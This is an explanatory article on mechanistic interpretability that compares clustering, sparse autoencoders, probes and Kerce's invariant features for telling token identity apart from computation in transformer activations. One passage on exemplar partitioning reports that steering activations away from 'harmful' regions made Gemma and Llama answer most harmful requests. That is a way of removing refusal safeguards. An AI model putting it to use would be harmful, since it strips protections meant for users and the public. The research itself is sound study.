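# Features that track a transformer's computation rather than its words

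## Token identity and computation in a transformer's activations

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To do this, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer for each position in the text. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these activations, and the weights that produce them, to try to work out how a model arrives at its output.

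An activation mixes at least two kinds of information. One is token identity, which is the vocabulary item at that position regardless of context, and another is what the model is computing there. Simple methods for finding structure often recover the words, but a group of activations for the word "the" reveals little about computation. Several research groups have therefore looked for features (measurable properties of the model's internal state) that track the computation and stay the same when the words change.

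Sentences with mostly different words can require the same computation. The next word should be "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and "Alice" after "When Alice and Tom reached the office, Tom handed a letter to". Both require finding the name that occurs only once and copying it. A single token can also have different functions. The full stop is a decimal point in "3.14" but ends the sentence in "She left."

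### One prediction, layer by layer

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out much of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer.

The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector per vocabulary item. "Mary" therefore gets the same vector wherever it occurs, though GPT-2 adds a second vector for the position. The result is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output.

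Attention heads then copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position up to and including it. The match between query and key determines how much weight each position gets. The head takes a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each position separately by multiplying its vector by one matrix, applying a nonlinear function, and multiplying by another matrix. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mainly routing information between positions, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

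The circuit that handles the copying sentence has 26 heads. Some heads at the second "John" detect that the name has appeared before. Others, at the final "to", steer later heads away from "John". The final group, which Wang and colleagues call name mover heads, attend to "Mary" and write that name into the stream at "to". To check that these heads copy names in general, the team fed name vectors directly through each head's output matrices. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

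Finally, an unembedding matrix turns the last vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary item, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name a mean probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a rerun of the task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The two figures can both be correct, because a model can score "Mary" above "John" and still score a third word highest.

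Because every component only adds to the stream, the scores split into a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it, leaving out normalisation, as

$$\text{logits} = x_n W_U + \sum_{l,h} \text{Attn}^{l,h} W_U + \sum_{l} \text{FFN}^{l} W_U$$

where $x_n$ is the embedding of the last token, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and the two sums run over all attention heads and all feed-forward blocks. The term $x_n$ is why token identity is there from the start. In the example it is the embedding of "to", and it stays in the sum unless some later component writes a vector that cancels it. It can still get drowned out. *TIDE* (2026) traces two failures of standard transformers, one of them with rare tokens, to the fact that the architecture injects identity only once, and proposes supplying it again at every layer.

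The training loss compares the output at each position with the next token. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) shows that this pushes the final activation towards the unembedding vector of the true next token and away from all the others. So the vector at "to" starts as a vector for "to" but has to end up close to the unembedding vector for "Mary".

To find the depth at which this happens, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, decoded the activation at each layer into its nearest vocabulary items across 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, activations switched from matching the current token to matching the next one at around layer 17. In a passage about the Fourier transform, the position holding "chord" decoded to "chord" up to layer 9 and to "into", the actual next word, from layer 18. In between, it decoded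 mostly to "itself", which matches neither. The depth of the switch varies by token, and the neighbouring position still decoded to its own word, "musical", at layer 20. This kind of decoding assumes that middle layers store information in the format the output layer expects, so a nonsensical result there does not prove that the information is gone.

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained small models with two separate stacks of layers, one that stores context and one that predicts. Kim then measured how well a simple classifier could read the previous token and the next token from each layer, where a lower loss means an easier reading. In the larger version of the main design, the previous token stayed readable up to the top layer of the storage stack, with a loss of 2.03. In the prediction stack, that loss rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12. The next token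 remained hard to read from the storage stack, where the loss stayed near that of a baseline that uses only word pairs. An ordinary transformer has to store context and predict in the same vector, and Kim found that its loss on the previous token rose abruptly, from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. These results concern the token before the current one, so they bear more on stored context than on the identity of a position's own token.

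How much token identity survives also depends on the training task. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that in BERT, which is trained to fill in hidden words, most input tokens can be recovered at every layer, though less reliably in deeper ones. A readout fitted to layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens when applied to layers 11 and 12, which suggests that the encoding of token identity changes even where the information remains. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) found that representations of "is", "are", "was" and "were" became mixed together in a model trained to predict the next word but stayed distinct in a BERT-style model.

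### Methods for finding structure and for testing it

K-means clustering sorts vectors into k groups by placing k centres, assigning each vector to the nearest one, moving each centre to the mean of its group, and repeating the last two steps until nothing changes. It needs no labels, and it will divide any set of vectors whether or not the groups reflect anything the model uses. Researchers often compare two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) ran k-means on the output embedding matrix of the model OLMoE-1B-7B, which holds one fixed vector per vocabulary item. With 50 groups, one group held three-digit numbers. With 5,000, one held "bee", "bees" and "Honey". These clusters are clean and easy to name, even though the vectors don't depend on the words in any sentence. Clusters of activations can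 look just as good because they reflect token identity.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rebuilds an activation $h$ from a few active features out of a large learned set. An encoder computes feature strengths $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b)$, a decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat h = W_{\text{out}}z$, and training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The second term keeps most features at zero. Researchers then name each feature after the texts that activate it most. (A transcoder is similar, but it imitates what a layer does to its input.) This loss does not favour computation over words, so if token identity makes up much of $h$, the SAE has to use some features to represent it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls SAE features underdetermined as mechanisms, because they are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity.

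A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains, with labels, to predict some property from an activation, such as whether a full stop ends a sentence. High accuracy shows that the activation contains information about the property. Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that any later layer uses that information, since activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing. A common safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and check how accurate it still is.

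Ablation means removing a component's output and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. The simplest version sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, because later layers may rely on a component's average output, so they replaced each head's output with its mean over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name the head carries but keeps the information that it carries a name. When they ablated the name mover heads, other heads that normally do little took over the copying. A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the component had no role.

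In activation patching the researcher runs the model on one input and overwrites chosen activations with values from a run on another. If $M$ is a measure of the output, such as the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", the effect of patching components $S$ on input $x$ is

$$M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

where $\tilde h$ holds the values from the other run. The same operation can also repair a damaged run. Kim corrupted an earlier repeated passage, restored a single storage head, and recovered between 0.23 and 0.50 of the lost difference in scores in the models of the main design. A successful patch shows that the patched activation is enough to produce an effect. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, it does not show that the model needs it, because another pathway may produce the same behaviour.

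### Three tests of whether a feature tracks computation

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) group predictions by how a model's attention heads respond to small changes in the data. They say the method should separate instances of the same token that have different functions and group different tokens that share a function. In their results, predictions of a full stop fall into one cluster when it is inside a number and another when it ends a statement. The letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variable names after a multiplication sign.

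Each half of that requirement can be tested separately. In the substitution test, a researcher changes the words but keeps the computation the same, for instance by replacing Mary and John with Alice and Tom, and checks whether the feature keeps its value. In the context test, the researcher keeps the word but changes what the model has to do with it, as with the two full stops, and checks whether the feature changes. In both tests the researcher only observes the feature. In the intervention test, the researcher changes the feature inside the model and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

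A feature can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. A feature that always equals 1 passes the substitution test but carries no information, so it fails the context test. A direction in the final activations that stands for "the answer is Mary" passes the intervention test, because strengthening it should make the model say "Mary" more often. It fails the substitution test because it disappears when the answer becomes "Alice". A probe might also find a signal meaning "a name needs copying here" that is present for all names and absent from sentences that need no copying. If no later layer uses that signal, it passes the substitution and context tests but fails the intervention test.

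A feature can pass the context test without tracking sentence structure. For example, a feature that only detects a digit just before the full stop would separate "3.14" from "She left." A sentence like "She was born in 1990." would reveal the difference, so the result depends on the choice of test sentences. Published labels don't settle whether a feature tracks sentence structure either. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists several SAE features under names like "sentence-final periods". According to its description, one of them also fires on the digit after a decimal point. If that description is right, the feature at least partly fails the context test despite its name.

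Intervention results may hold only for the model tested. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) swapped the activations at full stops between inputs. In GPT-2 and a DeepSeek model, the pattern of effects across layers suggested that information about the whole first sentence moves onto its full stop, but the swap barely affected Gemma.

Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. Ferrando and colleagues say that features represent properties of the input that a human can interpret. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects it, so a structure must pass the intervention test to count as a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticizes the use of "feature" for both the internal component and the thing it represents, and recommends distinguishing the two.

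*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* discusses a proposal to define interpretability by the transformations under which an explanation keeps its meaning. It objects that if humans choose the transformations, they may miss structure that matters to the model's computation but is not invariant under those transformations. The same objection applies to the substitution test. A model might well process common and rare names differently, and a feature designed to ignore names would not reveal the difference.

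The word "mechanistic" has no settled meaning either. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify four uses, two of which describe research communities more than methods. Of the two technical uses, the narrow one requires causal evidence, and the broad one covers any study of a model's internals. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) instead requires translating the inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. A feature that has passed the substitution and context tests but has not been tested by intervention is mechanistic only in the broad sense.

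## Clustering the raw activations of a language model

The simplest way to look for structure inside a language model is to record its activations on a lot of text and run k-means on them. In 2026 a researcher did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to test whether clustering could find features without an SAE. The clusters were easy to name, and many of them were groups of similar words.

### Clusters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

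The researcher ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, each cut off after 512 tokens. The researcher recorded the residual stream after layer 20 (of 28) at every position except the first, which gave nearly 25 million activations.

The clustering used a random sample of 1 million of the 25 million activations. The researcher subtracted the mean from each activation and scaled the result to length 1, so that only its direction mattered. K-means sorted the sample into 64 clusters, then split each cluster in two, and kept splitting until there were 2,048. The researcher then assigned each of the 25 million activations to the nearest final cluster.

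Some of the first 64 clusters matched a word class, such as adjectives, verbs or nouns. Others matched a topic, such as place names or drug codes. Two rounds of splitting divided the noun cluster into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. The verb cluster split less cleanly, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" appearing on both sides.

The word "in" got several clusters, all descended from one of the original 64. One holds "in" after a verb, another "in" in medical text, and another "in" at the start of a sentence. The same word falls into different groups, which seems to pass the context test, but the medical cluster reflects a topic more than a function, and "In" at the start of a sentence normally has a capital letter, which makes it a different vocabulary item. The cluster for "in" after a verb is the best candidate for a grammatical function, though it might only reflect the preceding word.

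To measure how coherent the clusters were, the researcher gave Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of 20 text snippets with one token marked in each. One set came from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters, and Gemini had to identify the single-cluster set. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% for the features of an SAE trained on the same layer. The score was close to perfect with only 64 clusters.

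The researcher points out that the judge always saw the 20 best-matching snippets, but from pools of different sizes. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidates, so the judge saw the top 0.01%. The SAE had 65,536 features with only about 39 candidates each, so the judge saw roughly half of them, including weak activations that are often hard to interpret. Even with 2,048 clusters, each cluster would have about 5,000 candidates by the same arithmetic.

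A bigger problem is that the 97% score is evidence only that the snippets in each cluster have something in common, not that they share a computation rather than a word. Twenty snippets that all mark the word "in" are very easy to tell from a random mix. Grouping tokens by spelling would probably score close to 100% too, but the experiment didn't include that baseline.

### Patching in a cluster centre

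The researcher also intervened on the model by replacing the activation after layer 20 at the last token of a prompt. The replacement pointed from the overall mean towards the centre of a chosen cluster, and kept the original activation's distance from the mean. The model normally continued "import java" with ".io.InputStream". When the replacement pointed towards a cluster that mostly holds "org" in Java import paths, the model continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", as if the prompt had ended in "org". Another prompt stopped mid-sentence after "was". When the replacement pointed towards a cluster of sentence-final full stops, the model started its continuation with a capital letter.

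These examples show that the cluster centres can change the output. They fit a lexical reading well, in which the inserted vector carries "org" or a full stop and the later layers continue from that token. On a computational reading, the vector would carry something like "a new sentence starts next". The two readings are hard to separate here because the token largely determines what should follow. The layer's depth doesn't distinguish them either. Layer 20 of 28 is at about the same relative depth as the point where Lys and colleagues saw Gemma-2-2B switch from the current token to the next, so the activation may contain some of both.

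A better test would compare two clusters of the same token. If the centre for sentence-final full stops led the model to predict a capital letter and the centre for decimal points led it to predict a digit, the clusters would have to carry more information than the token's identity. The different clusters for "in" would allow a similar comparison. The researcher reports neither comparison and gives two examples with no success rate, so for now the lexical reading is the simpler one.

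### Exemplar partitioning

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses a different clustering algorithm and tests it more widely. It starts by estimating a common centre $\mu$ from a sample of activations, and then converts each activation $a$ to

$$\phi(a) = \frac{a - \mu}{\|a - \mu\|_2}$$

As in the Qwen experiment, this keeps only the direction from the centre. The user then picks a percentile $p$, and the algorithm sets a threshold at that percentile of the distances between sampled activations. If a new activation in the stream lies within the threshold of an existing exemplar, it joins the nearest exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar. The process stops when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, adds no new exemplar.

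The threshold therefore determines the number of regions. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the 10th percentile gave 203 regions and the 1st percentile gave 20,295. Exemplars stay fixed because Rumbelow found that moving averages often produced huge regions containing most of the data. The drawback is that the regions depend on the order of the stream. When Rumbelow rebuilt the regions in five different orders and matched them up, the 20% of regions that the method rated most reliable had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 between builds. The 20% rated least reliable averaged 0.59 to 0.62.

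Rumbelow tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts such as "references to debugging processes and tools". For each concept, the method uses labelled texts to choose the region that best detects it, then uses that region to distinguish new texts with the concept from texts without it. The score is the AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. At layer 20 of the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-2B-it, 5,796 regions scored 0.937. The strongest SAE baseline scored 0.911 and a supervised linear probe 0.946. Building the regions took about a thousandth as many tokens as training the SAE.

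However, a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words a text contains, scored 0.931 on the same benchmark. Vocabulary alone is enough to recognise most of these concepts, so a high score is weak evidence that a region tracks anything else.

Better evidence comes from positions where the token never changes. Chat models wrap every request in a fixed template, and Rumbelow clustered the activations at the template's last token for 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless requests. At the best layer of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, 99% and 100% of the harmful requests, respectively, fell into regions with no harmless ones. Since the token is always the same, only the earlier words could explain this separation at the level of vocabulary, but k-means on weighted word counts, with a similar number of clusters, put only 27% of harmful requests into purely harmful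 clusters.

Rumbelow then removed the part of the activation that lay along the harmful regions and inserted the average position of the harmless ones. In tests on 32 requests per model, doing this at layer 14 raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from 0 to 88% in Gemma and 91% in Llama. At the layers where the regions separated the requests most cleanly, the same swap raised it to only 22% in Gemma and 16% in Llama. How cleanly the regions separate requests at a layer is therefore a poor guide to whether an intervention there will work.

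Rumbelow expects word identity to make other features harder to find at ordinary positions. If an activation is a weighted sum of features, two activations are close together when they share the features with the largest weights. If a feature for grammatical role always appears with a more heavily weighted feature for the word, it may only divide each word's activations into smaller regions, and a label based on what the activations in a region share may still just name the word.

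A small experiment illustrates this. Rumbelow gave Gemma-2-2B prompts like "40 (blue) red", with every ordered pair of red, blue and yellow, and clustered the activations at the last token at layer 12. Comparing the regions with the known colours gave these adjusted Rand indices:

| Number of regions | Agreement with the final colour | Agreement with the ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.567 |
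| 5 | 0.725 | 0.821 |
| 7 | 0.558 | 0.988 |
| 9 | 0.529 | 0.952 |
| 29 | 0.213 | 0.463 |

With three regions, the clustering exactly matches the identity of the last token, so it fails the context test. With seven, it also separates activations by the colour in brackets, but only within each final colour. The substitution test requires a region for "blue in brackets" regardless of the final word, and no setting produced one. The activations do contain this information, since with three regions the second-nearest region always matched the colour in brackets, but assigning each activation to a single cluster discards it.

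### Explained variance

Clusters can also serve as a summary of the activations. If $c(a)$ is the centre of the cluster containing $a$, and $\bar a$ is the overall mean, the share of variance that the clusters explain is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_a \|a - c(a)\|^2}{\sum_a \|a - \bar a\|^2}$$

In an informal experiment on Pythia-70M, a small open model, k-means explained 72–87% of the variance at layers 3 and 4. It used about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters to match the sizes of the SAEs in the comparison. The experimenter first reported k-means figures as high as 90%, but revised them after readers noticed that they used a different definition of explained variance. SAEs often explained more than 90%, but they combine many features for each activation, whereas k-means uses one cluster centre. Someone who repeated the comparison on GPT-2 got about 87% for k-means with 3,072 clusters and 95% for an SAE with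 32 active features.

K-means is roughly an SAE with a single active feature, so it makes sense that the two methods are comparable. *SplInterp* (2025) describes SAEs as a generalisation of k-means. On 100 points in three clusters, its SAEs had lower error than plain k-means but higher error than k-means with a line fitted inside each cluster. Methods with similar scores can still find different things. When Rumbelow compared 203 exemplar regions with about 16,000 SAE features, only about one region in five had a close match.

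High explained variance is weak evidence of meaningful structure. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a single direction explains 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 of Pythia-1.4B, so a method could score above 90% there by capturing that direction alone. At the final layer, the figure was only 11%. In a vision model, the paper's SAEs missed just 1.3% of the total variance but 34% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The Pythia-70M experimenter also tried k-means on random data and got 70–85%, but warned that the code was unchecked. If that result holds up, we can learn almost nothing about language models from the 72–87%. Explained variance also varies a lot between set-ups. Rumbelow's 203 regions, for example, explained only about half of the variance in Gemma-2-2B.

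### How much of an activation is token identity

Most measurements of variance suggest that token identity doesn't dominate activations, although the Qwen clusters make it look as if it does. The variance measurements are not all of the same quantity.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, asked how well one fixed vector per word could replace the context-dependent vectors in GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, an older kind of language model. The measure takes all occurrences of one word and computes the share of their variance that lies along a single direction:

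$$\text{MEV} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Here the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of occurrences, largest first. Ethayarajh then subtracted the same quantity for a random mix of words, which left less than 5% on average in every layer of all three models. The subtraction matters most for GPT-2, where the raw figure was about 30% in most layers. GPT-2's activations share such a strong common direction that two random words in its last layer have a cosine similarity close to 1. For the same reason, Rumbelow subtracts a common centre before comparing directions.

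The 5% figure is compatible with lexical clusters because it describes only how occurrences of one word differ from each other, while k-means also depends on how far apart different words are. Ethayarajh found that two occurrences of the same word were still more similar to each other than two different words were. Function words such as "the", "of" and "to" varied the most with context, which is consistent with "in" having several clusters.

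A newer measurement compares words with each other directly. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied six models from the Pythia and OPT-BabyLM families, using words that occur in two roles, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They split the average activation of word $i$ in class $c$ into

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

where $\alpha$ belongs to the word, $\beta$ to the class, and $\gamma$ to the particular combination. Word identity accounted for 19–38% of the variance across tokens, the class for 1–3%, and the combination for 2–8%. The remaining 56–72% was specific to the context. The team first rescaled each dimension to the same spread, since a few extreme dimensions would otherwise have dominated the result.

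Context accounts for more of the variance than word identity does, but word identity is by far the largest part that recurs from one sentence to the next. The context part may be spread over thousands of situations. K-means forms a cluster only where many activations are close together, which would explain why the clusters look lexical even though most of the variance is not.

Because the class term is small, "walk" as a verb and "run" as a verb have little in common beyond what each word contributes. After Houghton and colleagues removed the word and class terms, a simple classifier could still tell nouns from verbs with 94% accuracy in Pythia-1.4B, so much of the information about a word's role is tied to the individual word. That favours clusters like "in after a verb" over a single cluster for everything that follows a verb.

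The next token doesn't account for most of the variation in activations either. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) grouped activations near the end of several models by next token. In most models, 79–91% of the variance was between activations with the same next token. Differences between next tokens of the same broad category accounted for only 4–13%.

Context-specific variance can reflect topic and neighbouring words as well as computation. In some settings, a few variables explain most of it. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studied models that have to infer a hidden task from their context. When the context was long, the task and the current token together explained most of the variance, and more of it in later layers.

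### Changes with depth

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* used k-means to measure what each layer keeps of the input token. The team took 5 million activations of the 1,000 most frequent tokens at each layer and sorted them into 10,000 clusters. They then estimated the mutual information between the token $T$ and the cluster $C$,

$$I(T;C) = H(T) - H(T \mid C)$$

which is the amount by which knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the token. With ten times as many clusters as tokens, there was room to separate every token and still have several clusters for each. In a model trained to predict the next word, the mutual information fell steadily with depth. In a translation model it fell much less. In a model trained to fill in hidden words, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Counting how many of an activation's nearest neighbours came from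 the same word gave a similar picture, so the result doesn't depend on the clustering.

Current models show a less regular pattern. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover the input token from each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, dropped to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and then fell again near the end.

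The same team also measured distances between whole sentences, checking whether each sentence was closer to a paraphrase than to a distractor with similar words but a different meaning. Errors caused by shared words occurred at every depth and were most common in the middle layers, where the probe was least accurate. Shared words can therefore pull activations together even where a linear probe identifies tokens poorly. Because k-means relies on distances, its clusters at those layers may still reflect shared words.

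Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, also found a strong lexical influence in deep layers. They compared the final activations of 38,000 prompts with the same models' activations for single tokens without context. The cosine similarity to the closest single token was very high at every layer, and the prompt's own last token was often among the closest. The ranking is better evidence of lexical influence than the high similarity, which means little on its own given the common direction that Ethayarajh described. Dooms and Wilhelm also see this influence in SAEs, and estimate that 35–45% of the features in one widely used set mainly reconstruct common tokens.

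*From Tokens to Words* (2024) studied words that are split into several tokens. From layer 8, the activation at the last token usually matched the embedding of the whole word, and the match rate peaked above 80% at layer 15. The model had computed a word that was not the token at that position, so a cluster of these activations could be lexical without tracking token identity.

### Clustering the output of one component

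Clustering the output of a single component avoids some of the token identity in the residual stream. An attention head's output can still encode specific words, as it does for the name mover heads in GPT-2, but it leaves out most of what the stream has accumulated.

*Mechanistic interpretability through clustering* demonstrates this approach on a transformer trained to add four-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer, the model must select the right digit from each number, add them, and account for any carry. The user picks one sum and one stage of the computation, such as a head's attention pattern or output, and looks up the sums with the closest activations at that stage. At some stages the neighbours reflect which digits the model is selecting, and at others they reflect the carry. Sums with different digits but the same carry would form a group based on computation. The demonstration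 reports no quantitative results, and the user has to judge by eye what the neighbours have in common. That is much easier for addition, where the necessary steps are obvious, than for ordinary text.

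## Features built to be invariant to words and positions

Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, describes how each prediction came about instead of clustering the model's internal vectors. The description is a list of 163 numbers, none of which identifies a word. They include the predicted token's probability at each layer and how strongly each attention head focused on one earlier position.

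Kerce developed these features on a small transformer trained on grade-school instructional text. The model has 6 layers, 6 attention heads per layer and GPT-2's vocabulary. Unusually, it keeps the token embeddings in a separate stream that never changes, and it scales each head's output with a learned gate.

### Three design rules

Kerce's first rule, token identity invariance, is that features should depend on how the model processes tokens, not on which tokens appear. Two predictions with the same attention patterns and layer-by-layer probabilities should get similar features, even if one context contains "cat" and the other "dog".

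The second rule, permutation invariance, is that features should not depend on absolute position. Kerce therefore summarises each head's attention with quantities like its maximum, which is the same wherever it occurs in the text.

The third rule, which Kerce calls topology preservation, concerns the layer at which a prediction settles. A prediction that settles at layer 1 should be closer to one that settles at layer 2 than to one that settles at layer 5. Kerce therefore stores the layer as a single number, because six yes-or-no features, one per layer, would make all layers equally far apart.

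### Reading a prediction at every layer

An ordinary transformer turns only its last activation into scores for the next token. Kerce's model does this at every layer, using the same matrix each time:

$$z^{(\ell)} = \text{LayerNorm}(x^{(\ell)})\,W_E^\top$$

Here $x^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, with layers numbered from 0 to 5, and $W_E$ is the embedding table, which also serves as the unembedding matrix. The training loss rewards good predictions at every layer:

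$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(z^{(5)}, y) + 0.1\sum_{\ell=0}^{4}\frac{\ell+1}{6}\,\text{CE}(z^{(\ell)}, y)$$

CE is the usual loss for predicting the true next token $y$. Early layers have small weights, about 0.017 for layer 0 and 0.083 for layer 4.

Most models are not trained this way. Researchers can still apply the output matrix to activations from their middle layers, a method called the logit lens. The tuned lens first applies a small learned correction for each layer to convert the activation to the format used by the output matrix. Barez and colleagues note that the logit lens, like a linear probe, gives only correlational evidence. The readings in Kerce's model are also only correlational.

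### The 163 features

Let $\hat y^{(\ell)}$ be the top-ranked token at layer $\ell$, so that $\hat y^{(5)}$ is the model's final prediction. The first six features give the probability of that final prediction at each layer, but only where the layer already ranks it first:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \begin{cases} P^{(\ell)}(\hat y^{(5)}) & \text{if } \hat y^{(\ell)} = \hat y^{(5)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

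The next six are margins over the second-highest probability at that layer, $p_2^{(\ell)}$, and then come five confidence drops between neighbouring layers:

$$m^{(\ell)} = p^{(\ell)} - p_2^{(\ell)}, \qquad \delta^{(\ell)} = \max(0,\; p^{(\ell-1)} - p^{(\ell)})$$

The stability layer is the earliest layer from which the top-ranked token no longer changes:

$$k^* = \min\{k : \hat y^{(\ell)} = \hat y^{(5)} \text{ for all } \ell \text{ from } k \text{ to } 5\}$$

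$k^*$ closely resembles prediction depth, which Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) defined for image classifiers in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. At each layer, they predicted an image's class from the 30 most similar training images, and found that predictions settle in later layers for images that look harder to classify. Kerce pairs $k^*$ with $\kappa$, the longest run of consecutive layers that rank the true next token first.

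The remaining features describe attention. If $A_h[t_q,t_k]$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $t_k$ when the model predicts from position $t_q$, and $g_h$ is the head's gate (between 0 and 1), the gated attention is $\tilde A_h = g_h A_h$. Kerce takes its peak over earlier positions,

$$a_h = \max_{t_k < t_q} \tilde A_h[t_q, t_k]$$

and its entropy, which measures how spread out it is:

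$$H_h = -\sum_{t_k<t_q} w_{t_k}\log w_{t_k}, \qquad w_{t_k} = \frac{\tilde A_h[t_q,t_k]}{\sum_{t'<t_q}\tilde A_h[t_q,t']}$$

If a head's peak is below 0.1, Kerce sets its entropy to 0. The gate has nearly switched off many such heads, and rescaling their tiny weights to sum to 1 would make noise look like structure.

Kerce computes peak and entropy at two layers, $k^*$ and the final layer. Each set has 36 slots, one for each head in the model.

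| Component | Features | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 6 probabilities, 6 margins, 5 drops | 17 |
| Stability | $k^*$ and $\kappa$ | 2 |
| Peak attention | 36 slots for layer $k^*$, 36 for the final layer | 72 |
| Attention entropy | 36 slots for layer $k^*$, 36 for the final layer | 72 |
| Total | | 163 |

Each layer has six heads, so at most six of the 36 slots in each set are filled, and the rest are zero. For any one prediction, at most 43 of the 163 features can be nonzero. In each of the two final-layer sets, the same 30 slots are always empty, so only 103 features can vary.

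### A worked example

Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept. Then the", and the model predicts "cat", which is also the true next word. These invented readings show how the prediction develops:

| Layer | Top token | Its probability | Second-highest probability | $p^{(\ell)}$ | $m^{(\ell)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | same | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 1 | cat | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
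| 2 | next | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 3 | cat | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | cat | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 5 | cat | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

"Cat" ranks first at layer 1 but not at layer 2, so $k^*$ is 3. The longest correct run is three layers, from 3 to 5, so $\kappa$ is also 3. The five drops are 0, 0.20, 0, 0 and 0.05.

Kerce interprets a drop as the model reconsidering its prediction. But the runner-up at layer 2 could well be "cat", with the same probability of 0.20 as at layer 1. The features would then show a drop of 0.20 only because another token had overtaken "cat".

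Now take one head at layer 3 with a gate of 0.75. The model predicts from the last word, "the", which gets 0.20 of the head's attention itself. Kerce leaves that out and counts only earlier positions:

| | The | cat | slept | . | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gated attention | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Share of the total | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

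The peak is 0.42. The entropy of the bottom row is 1.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), out of a maximum of $\log 5 = 1.61$. Both numbers go into this head's slots for layer 3.

If "dog" replaces "cat" everywhere and all the internal readings stay the same, the calculation looks up the probability of "dog" where it previously looked up that of "cat", and finds the same values. The maximum and the entropy do not depend on the words. All 163 numbers are therefore unchanged, as the first rule requires.

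This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because any feature computed from the readings stays the same when the readings do. Kerce's features differ from others in discarding the direction of each activation, which carries much of the information about the word. The substitution test is harder to pass, because the readings themselves must stay the same when the words are swapped. "Cat" and "dog" have different embeddings, so they produce different queries and keys and probably somewhat different attention. Kerce does not report a test of this kind.

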